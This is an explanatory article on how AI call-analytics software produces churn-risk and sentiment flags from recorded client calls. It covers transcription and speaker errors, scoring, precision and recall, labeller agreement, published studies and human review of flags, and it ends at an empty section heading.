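# Human review of churn-risk and sentiment flags that AI draws from client calls

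## How a client call becomes a risk flag

Companies that sell by subscription or fixed-term contract record many of their calls with clients, and a growing number use software to analyze the recordings. The software transcribes the call, labels what the client said as positive, neutral or negative (the client's *sentiment*), and combines the result with other data to estimate how likely the client is to leave. *Churn* means that a client ends a subscription or contract, wholly or in part. *Renewal risk* is the estimated probability that a client will not renew when the contract ends. If the estimate passes a level set by the company, the software adds a *flag*, such as "at risk of not renewing", to the call or the client's account, and staff or other software then act on it.

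Companies use software to score client calls partly because surveys sent after the call work badly. According to TechTarget's *How AI inferred sentiment analysis unlocks customer insights*, mostly delighted or deeply frustrated clients reply. Software can score every call without asking the client anything, but the score is an inference and is sometimes wrong. Some companies therefore have a *reviewer*, a person who checks a flag before the company acts on it. The errors a reviewer can catch depend a good deal on how the flag was produced.

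### From the recording to the flag

In an invented case, a chain of eleven veterinary clinics pays £24,000 a year for appointment software and has ten weeks left on its contract. The vendor's account manager calls the chain's operations director to discuss renewal. The call is friendly and lasts eighteen minutes. The director mentions that her board wants two other quotes before it signs anything, which is routine at the chain, and complains mildly about an invoice.

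The phone system records the call. ContactBabel's *The UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide 2025* (2025), a market-research survey, found that about 96% of UK contact centres record calls. Some systems keep each speaker on a separate channel, while others mix both voices into one, which makes it harder to tell later who said what.

A speech-recognition program then writes out a transcript. It makes mistakes, for instance with names, on bad lines or when people talk at once. Getting one sound wrong can turn "we're not leaving" into "we're now leaving."

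Next the software has to work out who said what, a step called diarization. On a mixed recording, it can only tell speakers apart by the sound of their voices. In this call it makes one mistake, attributing the account manager's sentence "I know, it's been a frustrating few months for you" to the client.

Some systems then score each turn of the conversation separately, using a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples. Others give the whole transcript to a large language model and ask for one verdict. destinationCRM's *CallMiner Adds AI Capabilities* describes a commercial product that labels an entire contact positive, neutral or negative, using classifiers built from the buyer's own recent calls. The vendor claims that this copes with mixed emotions and industry jargon, but the announcement gives no error rate. A system that gives a single label also needs some way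 to classify a call that is pleasant for seventeen minutes and sour for one. In the clinics' case, the misplaced sentence and the grumble about the invoice tip the label to negative.

Much of a call can be lost at this stage. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system in which a language model reduces each transcript to 15 to 20 words giving the main reason for the call. The later steps (grouping calls by topic, spotting new trends) start from that description. The system does not estimate churn, but a churn system that works from summaries also loses whatever they leave out. To save money, Embar and colleagues also tried deleting words from the transcript before the model processed it. With a fifth of the text left, their quality score, which is based on whether the description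 contradicts one written by a human annotator, fell from 88.9 to 84.3 on shipping calls and from 85.0 to 81.6 on IT help-desk calls. The average loss is modest, but a renewal call can depend on one sentence, such as the director's remark that the other quotes are routine, and an average score doesn't show whether that sentence was lost.

The vendor then combines the call with its other data on the client, such as earlier calls, product log-ins, support tickets and payments. A common method, logistic regression, adds up a weight for each signal and converts the sum, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose every account starts at −2.2, which alone means a risk of 10%. The model adds 0.9 for recent negative calls, 0.8 for a mention of rival suppliers and 0.4 for falling log-ins, and subtracts 0.4 because the clinics have been clients for six years. The sum is −0.5, which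 gives a risk of 38%.

The company flags accounts that score above a *threshold* of 30%, so the clinics get a flag. If the software had attributed the sentence about the frustrating months to the right speaker and labelled the call neutral, the sum would have been −1.4 and the risk 20%, which is too low for a flag.

The flag goes into the customer relationship management (CRM) database with the score and an *evidence snippet*, the words from the call that the software shows as grounds for the flag. Here the snippet reads "it's been a frustrating few months for you", under the director's name. The words "for you" may mean that someone else said this to the director.

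Finally, a person or an automatic rule acts. TechTarget describes an automatic response to negative scores that pile up around a phrase such as "unauthorized charge". The analytics software works with the customer database and the billing system to flag accounts, change the routing of billing calls, or add a question to the client's next survey, such as how likely the client is to explore other providers if the company doesn't fully reverse the charge. If the flag is wrong, a client who had no thought of leaving will get that question too.

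### How common the practice is

Nearly every contact centre records calls, but far fewer predict customer behaviour. ContactBabel's *The UK Customer Experience Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2025) draws on answers from 211 UK organisations between September and November 2025. Of these, 34% used AI to transcribe calls, 31% to analyse sentiment across many calls, and 17% to analyse sentiment during calls. Only 9% used AI to predict customer behaviour, the listed use closest to a churn flag. Another 53% planned to do so within two years, but ContactBabel cautions that contact centres' spending does not always match their stated plans. Among those already using AI for prediction, 48% said they had seen the result they wanted, though this sample is small.

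Metrigy, another market-research firm, has a higher figure that circulates more widely. It put the use of inferred sentiment at 15% of companies in early 2023 and 45% in early 2025, according to a TechTarget article by Metrigy's own vice president of research. The study behind the figure covered 1,104 companies, but Metrigy reports that nearly all of them already use AI to some extent, so the sample probably leans towards adopters.

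The gap between the two firms narrows for the broader category of interaction analytics, meaning software that looks for patterns across calls, emails and chats. *The Value of Interaction Analytics* (Gareiss, 2025) puts use at 49.8%, based on the same Metrigy study. The ContactBabel guide of late 2025 gives 49% in its text, but its chart adds up to 42%, the same as in the firm's earlier survey. In that earlier survey, 58% of large contact centres used such software, compared with 32% of small ones. For sentiment analysis in particular, a fair estimate for 2025 is between a third and a half of companies, with the lower end more likely for the UK. Both firms sell research to the industry they survey.

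One independent source measures the monitoring of employees rather than clients. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, including tools that monitor the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, puts the share of firms that monitor workers' conversations and communications at 55% in the United States, 8% in Japan and 6% in the European countries. These tools need not involve AI, but they matter here because a recording of a client is nearly always a recording of an employee as well.

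### What hangs on a flag

The mildest use of a flag is to set the order of call-backs. If the flag is wrong, the account manager loses an hour and another client waits longer. If the software misses a client who is about to leave, nobody calls until the cancellation notice arrives.

Discounts cost more. If the vendor offers the clinics 15% off to keep them when they would have stayed anyway, it gives away £3,600 a year. The vendor bears that loss, but the discount is also somewhat unfair to clients who never sounded unhappy and still pay full price.

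The flag may also escalate the account to a senior manager or a retention team. If the flag is wrong, the client's operations director gets a worried call about a problem she doesn't have, and the account manager has to explain a conversation that went well.

The error also affects revenue forecasts. A finance team that multiplies each contract's value by its chance of renewal will record the clinics' contract as £14,880 if the churn risk is 38%, and £19,200 if it is 20%. Over several hundred accounts, errors in both directions partly cancel out. But if the risk scores are consistently too high, the forecast will be too low, and a department may have its budget cut as a result.

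AI analysis of a call can also be used to appraise the employee on it. Equitable Growth (2026) describes software that tracks the tone, emotion and content of call-centre conversations to monitor workers' performance and suggest in real time what they should say. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that some employers used the software's assessments purely for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who received them as coaching could supply the context themselves and follow the suggestions that made sense, but in evaluations the context was often oversimplified or missing. In the OECD survey, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance, though these figures cover all kinds of work, not just calls. If the clinics' "negative" call goes on the account manager's record, his sympathetic sentence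 will count against him.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose the vendor ran its software on 100 renewal calls, each with a different client, and knew which clients would leave if nobody stepped in. The numbers are again invented.

| | Client would leave | Client would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| No flag | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all clients who would leave, flagged or not, 20 out of 100, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged clients who are truly at risk, 16 out of 28, or 57%. *Recall* is the share of at-risk clients who are flagged, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clients not at risk who are flagged, 12 out of 80, or 15%.

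People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of non-churning clients that the software flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 15% when 43% of the flags a reviewer sees are wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 80 of a portfolio's 1,000 accounts would churn, software with the same recall and false-positive rate would be right in slightly under a third of its flags.

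Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of limited use. It is 84% here, but a worthless program that never flagged anybody would reach 80% on the same calls.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the vendor raises it from 30% to, say, 45%, the software might flag 15 clients and be right about 11 of them. Precision rises to 73% and the false-positive rate drops to 5%, but recall falls to 55%, so nine clients leave without warning instead of four. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

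*Calibration* is a property of the scores, not the flags. Scores are calibrated when about 30% of the accounts scored at 30% go on to churn, and likewise at other levels. Software can rank clients correctly and still be badly calibrated. If it halved every risk score, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the list of call-backs if the company also halved its threshold. But the revenue forecast would be badly off, because it uses the scores rather than the ranking.

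### Where a person can step in

A company can have a person review each flag before acting on it. The reviewer reads the snippet, plays the part of the call around it, and either approves or dismisses the flag. In the clinics' case, half a minute of audio would show that the sentence was attributed to the wrong speaker. Review before action is the only arrangement that stops a mistaken email or discount before it reaches the client. However, it takes time on every flag, right or wrong. In the table, that means 28 reviews for each 100 calls, and clients who really are leaving have to wait for their flags to be reviewed.

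Alternatively, the software acts at once and a person can reverse the action afterwards. This suits actions that are easy to undo, such as changing a client's place in the call-back queue or a line in a forecast. It works poorly for discounts, because withdrawing an offer may annoy a client who was content. Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. A client is unlikely to complain about an undeserved discount, and an employee can only object to an undeserved bad mark if they know about it.

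The remaining option is a periodic check, in which someone samples calls every month or quarter and compares the software's labels with their own judgment. This comes too late for most of the accounts in the sample, but it can reveal patterns, such as the software swapping speakers far more often on mixed recordings than on two-channel ones. Unlike a review of flags alone, it can also find clients the software missed, like the four in the table, if the sample includes calls without flags.

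A company can use all of these together, but it still has to decide who is accountable for a wrong result. The OECD found that managers who use software to direct or assess staff were most often concerned about unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), followed by not being able to follow the software's logic (27%). The clinics' flag would raise both concerns. The error began in the speaker separation, the 30% setting a sales manager chose turned it into a flag, and the reviewer sees one sentence attributed to the wrong person.

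## Deciding what to detect and labelling calls to test against

Measuring how often the software is wrong requires first deciding what it should detect. The clinics' flag, "at risk of not renewing", is a forecast, but a label on the wording of one call pushed the score over the threshold. Products for analysing calls tend to treat four targets as one: a stated wish to cancel, negative wording, an emotion inferred from the call, and a forecast that the client will leave. The correct label for the same call can be yes for one target and no for another.

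### What would make a label true

A stated wish to cancel is the easiest to check. The label is true if the client said, in whatever words, that it intends to end a service or let it lapse, and anyone can confirm this the same day by playing the recording. Software still sometimes gets it wrong. *Churn Intent Detection in Multilingual Chatbot Conversations and Social Media* (2018) points out that a program has to distinguish between wanting to switch to a service and wanting to switch away from it. "We're moving all eleven clinics to you" and "we're moving all eleven clinics from you" differ by one word. The paper treats a stated wish as enough evidence that the customer will probably leave. That may be true of consumers who complain online, but a business client that talks of cancelling ten weeks before renewal may only want a lower price.

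A label of negative wording is correct if people who know the language and the trade would call the client's words negative. They can judge that as soon as the call is over. If they disagree, no further fact would settle the matter.

An emotion label such as "angry" is true if the client felt angry. Only the client can know that, and they know it more reliably during the call than a week later. Everyone else, including the account manager on the call, is guessing.

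A forecast that a client will leave by a certain date can't be checked on the day of the call, because nobody knows yet, including the client. The vendor has to wait ten weeks to learn whether the clinics leave. It also has to define leaving. *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication* (2015) counted contract customers as churners when they stopped the contract and prepaid customers when they had not topped up for two months. It left out customers with bad debts because they behave differently. A different rule would have produced a different base rate from the same customers. If the account manager acts on the flag and the client stays, the flag may have been wrong or the account manager's effort may have worked.

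For some ordinary calls, the right label depends on which of the four targets you are trying to detect. The table gives the right labels for five invented clients, as far as anyone could determine them.

| Client | Stated wish to cancel | Negative wording | Emotion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is polite, has already signed with a competitor and doesn't mention it | No | No | Unknown | Leaves |
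| Is angry on every call and stays for years | No | Yes | Anger | Stays |
| Cancels one of three services | Yes, for one service | Usually no | Unknown | Leaves in part |
| Remarks, "Lovely, another outage, just what we needed" | No | Yes, though the words are positive | Probably annoyance | Unknown |
| Complains at length about its card-payment company | No | Yes, but not about the vendor | Annoyance at someone else | Unknown |

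The polite client who is about to leave is the hardest for a reviewer to judge. If the software flags this client because log-ins have dropped, a reviewer who listens to the call will probably dismiss the correct flag, because nothing on the recording supports it. With the angry client, the software can identify angry wording correctly every time and the company can still be wrong to expect a cancellation.

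The client that cancels one of three services has churned in part, but a system with only the labels "leaves" and "stays" can't record that. Recording which service the client is ending and how much it is worth helps. The complaint about the card-payment company similarly needs a field for the target of the complaint. Sarcasm is mostly a problem with transcripts, since a person who hears the tone will seldom take "lovely" at face value.

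### Building the test set

A test set is a sample of calls that people have labelled, which the company compares with the software's labels. Building one starts with a written definition. For a stated wish to cancel, it might read: "The client says that it will end a service or let it lapse. Put conditional statements ('if the price goes up, we're off') in a separate class. Do not count a request for other quotes." Under this definition, the clinics' call does not count as a stated wish to cancel. Without it, one labeller would probably treat the director's remark about two other quotes as a warning and another would ignore it.

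Several people then label each call without conferring. They should work from the recording, because a transcript that attributes the account manager's sentence to the client will lead them to the same mistake as the software.

They should also label the calls without seeing the software's answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of labelling texts with language models, two people first checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When they later labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The study is too small to rule out that seeing the answers sways labellers. The extra time is justified for a test set, because if labellers start from the software's answers, the test partly compares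 the software with itself.

The number of labellers to use depends on the budget. A study at the Dutch telecoms company KPN used five. MSP-Podcast, a large collection of unacted speech from podcasts on which many emotion-recognition systems are trained and tested, uses at least five. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that an earlier release contained 151,654 utterances from more than 1,500 speakers, totalling over 237 hours. MSP-Podcast sets each clip's emotion category by majority vote and averages ratings on a scale, such as how positive or how agitated the speaker sounds.

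Some clips have no majority label. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) labels such clips "No Agreement" and excludes them from the test set. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which uses recordings of actors, goes further and recommends dropping every utterance below a certain level of agreement, which raises the reliability score of the rest to an accepted standard.

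Dropping split calls is defensible in research on clear cases, but a company that does it will overrate its software, because live calls include doubtful ones. Suppose labellers are unanimous on 80 of 100 calls and split on 20, and the software matches the majority on 72 of the clear calls and 10 of the split ones. Its accuracy is 90% if the company drops the split calls and 82% if it keeps them. The company should keep them and report both figures. It could also keep the individual votes. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) turns the votes on each clip into probabilities, so that three votes out of five for anger become 60%, and trains its model to predict those probabilities.

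### Cohen's kappa

Two labellers will agree on many calls by luck, particularly if most calls are unremarkable. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of calls on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose labellers A and B mark the wording of 100 calls as negative or not.

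| | B: negative | B: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: not negative | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The labellers agree on 15 + 70 of the 100 calls, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. A says "negative" for 25% of calls and B for 20%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "negative" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of calls and both "not negative" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.65. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, which is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

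A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call anything above about 0.7 good, though that threshold is a convention. For three or more labellers, they use related measures, mainly Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, and interpret them in much the same way.

Kappa can be low when a label is rare, even if the labellers agree on most calls. Suppose A and B each hear a wish to cancel in five of 100 calls, but only two of those calls are the same. They agree on 94 calls, but chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37. The low figure is informative here because they disagree on six of the eight calls that either of them flagged. It is best to report the raw counts alongside kappa.

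### How disagreement limits the score

If the software copied A's verdict on all 100 calls in the first table, it would score 85% against B. Nobody could tell from that score whether the software or B was wrong on the other 15 calls. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy therefore means little unless buyers also know how often the labellers agreed with each other, and a gap of two or three points between rival products may be due entirely to the choice of labeller.

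The same person may also label the same clip differently at different times. *Style Amnesia* (2025), which looks at agreement in widely used collections of emotional speech, cites a self-agreement rate of about 70%. Software can still match that person's labels more than 70% of the time. In a simple case with two labels, a labeller who gives their usual answer to any call with probability p will repeat themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 70% when p is about 0.82. Software that always gave the labeller's usual answer would match a single round of labels about 82% of the time, and no software could expect to do better.

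Taking a majority vote reduces the effect of labellers' slips. If three such labellers share the same usual answers and slip independently, their majority gives the usual answer about 91% of the time. But adding a fourth or fifth labeller won't settle a disagreement over a remark that can fairly be taken in two ways.

Much of the disagreement seems to be of that stubborn kind. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four standard test collections. At least four of the five labels, including the original, matched in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. Average kappa between pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. The collections consist of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, textbook-style everyday exchanges, and acted scenes, so the figures don't apply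 directly to client calls. The researchers also made sure that the sample included every emotion, which probably made it harder to label than a random one.

They also tested language models on three of the collections. On one set of *Friends* dialogue, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.70 to 0.72 for neutral utterances but 0.43 to 0.56 for anger and 0.25 to 0.33 for fear. On the everyday exchanges, the models' answers differed from the original label for nearly half of the utterances with a negation or an exclamation mark. Negations such as "We're not unhappy" are fairly common on renewal calls.

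Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors reflect real ambiguity, and they propose asking a language model whether each emotion is plausible in context, so that more than one label can count as correct. This may score models more fairly, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to call the client. If "annoyed" and "neutral" are both acceptable, the test can no longer distinguish a false flag from a correct one.

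### Figures from real conversations

The highest recent agreement figures come from short customer-service chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which a language model rated customers' sentiment on a five-point scale. The model matched human labels on 91% of 500 ratings of customers' initial sentiment (kappa 0.84) and on 87% of 500 ratings on a second sentiment measure (0.82). If the researchers used unweighted kappa, the figures for initial sentiment imply chance agreement of about 44%, so the model's high agreement isn't just due to nearly every customer being neutral.

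In one of the published errors, a customer asked why a payment function worked for a first order but not for later ones. The model rated this mildly negative and the human raters rated it neutral. In another, a customer said "hello" and asked why they couldn't use their red envelopes, a kind of voucher. The model rated this neutral and the humans rated it mildly negative. The researchers attribute the first error to missing context and the second to the friendly greeting. But the two questions are nearly the same, and it isn't obvious why the humans rated them differently.

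Labellers agree less when the labels are emotions. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people write to what they believed was an automated customer-service agent. A person was typing the replies and steering each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad end. The scenarios were staged, but the participants wrote their own messages. On 838 of those messages, three outside labellers reached a kappa of 0.96 for gratitude, which is easy to recognise from phrases like "thank you", 0.55 for anger, 0.35 for disappointment and 0.32 for annoyance. A company looking for clients at risk would presumably care most about disappointment and annoyance, since a client may well leave without ever becoming angry.

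The participants also labelled their own feelings in their first conversation, and the outside labellers' labels agreed poorly with theirs (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21). Of the messages that either group marked as angry, both groups marked 23%. For annoyance, the figure was 15%. Study participants have less at stake than a client with a contract, and these participants labelled their feelings after the fact. Even so, this is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether an outsider can tell what a customer feels.

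Agreement between labellers was also low in two other recent sets of conversations. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, the emotion tags that three raters gave to the same turns overlapped by 22.5% on average. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), labellers had a written description of the emotion, but their agreement was still only 0.53 overall and 0.23 for disgust.

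Labellers agree much more when speech is acted or the list of labels is short, so a buyer should check whether a vendor's figures come from either kind of test. In *EmoTale* (2025), two people labelling speech by Danish actors reached an agreement score of 0.71. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), pairs of labellers choosing only between angry, calm and panic scored 0.84 to 0.88. None of these studies used recorded calls between a company and its business clients, which are longer than a chat message and usually more guarded.

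### Whether anyone can infer emotion from a call

Low agreement might only mean that labelling needs more care. Some scientists and regulators argue, more fundamentally, that outward signs don't reveal feelings reliably enough for people or machines to identify them.

The best-known case against reading emotion from faces is a 2019 review of more than 1,000 studies by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission by an American privacy group, summarizes three findings from the review: people don't reliably make the same face when they feel the same emotion, no set of facial movements belongs to one emotion alone, and culture and context change what a face conveys. EPIC concludes that the technology doesn't work and should be banned in all settings, which goes further than a finding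 of limited reliability can support.

The review is also about faces, so applying its three doubts to voices seems reasonable but is an argument by analogy. EPIC gives a more direct example involving sound, an "aggression" detector that some American schools installed. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed it in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. Its makers had trained it in a Dutch pub district. This is good evidence against that product and a warning about moving software from one setting to another, but it doesn't show that a better-trained detector must fail.

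The Dutch data protection authority examined emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and chatbots in a July 2025 report. According to the authority's announcement on PrivacyWeb, one example in the report is the use of a caller's voice to analyse their emotional state. The authority found that it isn't always clear how such systems recognise emotions or whether the results are reliable, and that people don't always know a company is using them. It called the assumptions behind many of the systems controversial. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that people don't all experience an emotion in the same way and that "a loud voice is not always an expression of anger". MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) quotes the phrase "dubious and risky". The announcement contains no error rates, so it is best read as a regulator's judgment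 of the field. It carries weight in Europe partly because the EU already bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

Research on emotion in speech offers a partial answer. *Style Amnesia* argues that people perceive emotion in speech differently, so imperfect agreement reflects the subject matter rather than careless labelling. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) makes the same argument about a much lower reliability of 0.14, which its experts reached when listening for 40 emotions in 12,600 clips. It attributes the low figure to the complexity of fine-grained perception.

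This answer defends the labellers, but it also changes what the label describes. Barrett's objection is much weaker if the label records what listeners hear in a voice, not what the speaker feels. A company can test such a label with a panel of listeners and report how far they agreed, but that wouldn't justify putting "client is angry" on the account. The evidence supports little more than "most listeners would hear annoyance", and may not support even that when there are 40 emotions to choose from.

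A label that records only how a client sounds could still help forecast churn. Clients who sound annoyed may leave more often, whatever they feel, or most may be like the angry client who stays for years. The vendor can find out by comparing the labels with its renewal records.

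## Measuring how often the software is wrong

Vendors could compare their churn flags with renewal records, but few publish the result. The most detailed public test on recorded calls comes from the Dutch telecoms company KPN. In *Actionable Interpretability for Churn Classification*, Sauter, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared three programs that sort customer-service calls into "churn" and "no churn", and all three scored above 0.9 out of 1. The test was small, though, and the task was easier than forecasting a renewal.

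### The KPN test

The researchers trained their own program on 200 transcripts, half of them churn calls. They tested it on another 200, of which the paper says 28 were churn calls. A call counted as churn if most of five annotators had labelled it "cancel subscription", one of 14 categories. Cancelling or downgrading part of a subscription counted too. The calls were short, averaging about 270 words.

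KPN's existing program uses BERTje, a Dutch language model, and reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a call. The second program, GPT-4, reads the whole transcript and gives a verdict. The third, the researchers' own, is a "text bottleneck model". In it, GPT-4 answers seven fixed questions about the call, such as whether the customer mentions switching provider, and picks out the words that support each answer. Each answer has a score between −3 and +3, and a logistic regression, the method also used for the clinics' 38%, weights the scores to produce the verdict.

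The weights are public, so anyone can see how much each signal counts toward a verdict. Naming a competitor adds 8.55 to the churn side of the sum, a vaguer hint at other providers adds 2.85, and dissatisfaction with the price adds only 2.01. With these weights, the clinics' director would probably raise her churn score more by mentioning two other quotes than by complaining about the price.

| Program | F1 | Kappa |
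|---|---|---|
| KPN's existing program | 0.908 | 0.843 |
| Text bottleneck model | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.949 | 0.900 |

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier table of 100 renewal calls, precision was 57% and recall 80%, so F1 is 0.67. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 falls well below their average. A program that flags nearly everyone might have 100% recall and 10% precision, which average 55%, but its F1 is 0.18. F1 also gives a missed churner and a false flag equal weight, though few companies would consider them equally bad.

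Much of the bottleneck model's score comes from people's work on its questions. When GPT-4 wrote the questions on its own, accuracy after eight questions was between 64% and 72% in three attempts. A program that never answered "churn" would get 86% on a test set with 28 churn calls in 200. KPN's churn specialists then helped to rewrite the questions and added two of their own, about moving house and changing the service package.

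### What the KPN programs got wrong

Sauter and colleagues read the calls on which the programs disagreed. KPN's existing program often failed when the customer came to the point after the 512-token limit. GPT-4 tended to mistake partial cancellations for ordinary subscription changes.

The bottleneck model missed customers who confirmed a cancellation without giving a reason, because nothing they said was relevant to any of its seven questions. It also made errors when the only sign was weak, such as a customer no longer using the service, or when a customer disliked the price and contract terms but had no plan to switch. The model could therefore miss a business client who tells a supplier in one polite sentence that it is leaving, even though this model gives the best explanations of its results.

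### How firm the KPN figures are

The paper doesn't report how many of the 28 churn calls each program found. If one found 26, its recall would be 93%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true recall rates that fit such a result) of 77% to 98%. With so few churn calls, missing one more noticeably lowers the score. A program with two false flags has an F1 of 0.93 if it finds 26 calls and 0.91 if it finds 25. That difference is larger than the gap between KPN's existing program and the bottleneck model.

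Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. With 28 churn calls, no whole-number counts of hits and false flags produce any of the paper's three F1 scores to the four decimals printed. Averaging over several runs could explain this. A later analysis is harder to explain. The researchers sort all 400 calls into four groups and give the churn rate of each, and those rates add up to 199 churn calls. The total should be 128, with 100 in training and 28 in the test.

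If about half of the test calls were churn calls, the scores overstate how well the programs would do where churn is rarer. A program that finds 92% of churn calls and wrongly flags 8% of the rest has an F1 of 0.92 on a half-and-half test. With 28 churn calls and 172 others, it finds about 26 of the churn calls and wrongly flags about 14 of the others, and its F1 drops to 0.76.

The paper also has a smaller discrepancy in the bottleneck model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The value is 0.9675 in the text but 0.9254 in the results table. Anyone relying on the study should ask for the raw counts.

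The researchers also admit that they didn't check whether GPT-4's answers to the seven questions match a person's, and that they didn't examine errors in the transcripts. They asked GPT-4 the questions three times and got the same answer each time in 94% of cases, but it could have repeated the same mistakes.

The study's main limitation is that it detects only a stated wish to cancel. It doesn't predict who will leave, and nobody checked whether the customers left. An F1 of 0.92 is good evidence that software can tell cancellation calls from calls about a broken router, but not that it can identify a polite client who has already signed with a competitor and doesn't mention it.

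### Forecasting from calls

In *Call Me Maybe*, an MIT student project sponsored by the American cable company Comcast, SriDaran and Wolf tried to predict whether a residential customer who had phoned would choose to leave within seven days. Their poster is undated, but they used a text-processing model released in March 2024, so the work dates from then or later.

Comcast already had a model that used account data and the reason for the call, as captured by the phone menu. The students added the transcript. They split it into 100-word segments, turned each segment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and fed the result and the other data to a standard prediction program.

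The poster reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) score, which is the largest value of recall minus the false-positive rate at any threshold. A score of 0 means the software can't distinguish customers who leave from those who stay, and 100 means it separates them perfectly. Comcast's existing model scored 43.8. With the transcript of the finished call, the score rose to 64.9, and a version that can run during the call reached 61.9.

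The students' results depended heavily on how they prepared the text. Converting the whole transcript at once gave only 55.7, and having a language model summarise it first gave 59.1. The summaries probably left out information that the segments kept.

With transcripts, the model's KS score of 64.9 is consistent with 80% recall and a 15% false-positive rate. Without them, its score of 43.8 would mean a false-positive rate of about 36% at the same recall. The poster doesn't give the share of callers who leave within a week, but if it were 20 in 1,000, both models would find 16 of them. The model without transcripts would also flag about 355 customers who stay, compared with about 147 for the model with transcripts. That is a big improvement, but about nine out of ten flags from the model with transcripts would still be wrong.

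Some of the gain may come from models picking up stated plans to leave rather than forecasting, since customers who leave within a week have often said so on the phone. Customers who say they want to leave may still stay. In the poster's example call, a customer says "I need to cancel my service" but stays after the agent offers a lower bill.

The students estimate that the post-call model would identify 20% more high-risk customers, which might save Comcast $1.1 million or more a month in revenue. They based this on rounded public figures and still listed a trial as a next step. A seven-day forecast for households is weak evidence either way for a vendor with ten weeks left on a contract.

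### What a minute of talk can predict

A third study, *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025), used sales calls rather than calls from customers already complaining or leaving. A European telecoms company made the 11,627 calls to offer its mobile customers an electricity contract, and only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to predict from the first 60 seconds whether a call would fail.

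On calls it hadn't seen, the program had an AUC of 94%, which means that if you pick one failed call and one successful call at random, it gives the failed one the higher risk of failure 94% of the time. That is a strong result, but AUC is easy to confuse with accuracy. An accuracy of 94% would be worthless here, because 94.5% of the calls failed and predicting failure every time would be more accurate.

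Manzoor and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to give up on a call. They tested it on recorded calls, so it never cut anyone off. A version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have saved 36% of the salespeople's time and lost four of 132 sales (two, according to the paper's introduction). A version that could also quit after 30 seconds would have saved 54% of the time. The paper's breakdown by salesperson shows that this version would have kept 110 of the 132 sales, a loss of one in six, although the abstract describes it as preserving nearly all sales.

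The bolder version is still expected to raise sales by 37%, on the assumption that salespeople would use the time saved for new calls that are just as promising. That is plausible in telemarketing, but an account manager has a fixed list of clients and can't replace the ones the software drops.

Six months later, the researchers applied the same programs, without retraining, to a campaign for the company's cheaper brand, with a similar offer and mostly different salespeople. The cautious version lost 77 of 405 sales, or 19%, up from 3%. Its expected gain fell from 33% to 10%, and the bolder version's from 37% to 16%. This is the most useful result for a buyer of churn software, because software that a vendor tested on last year's clients may well lose accuracy in the same way.

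### Everyday call labels

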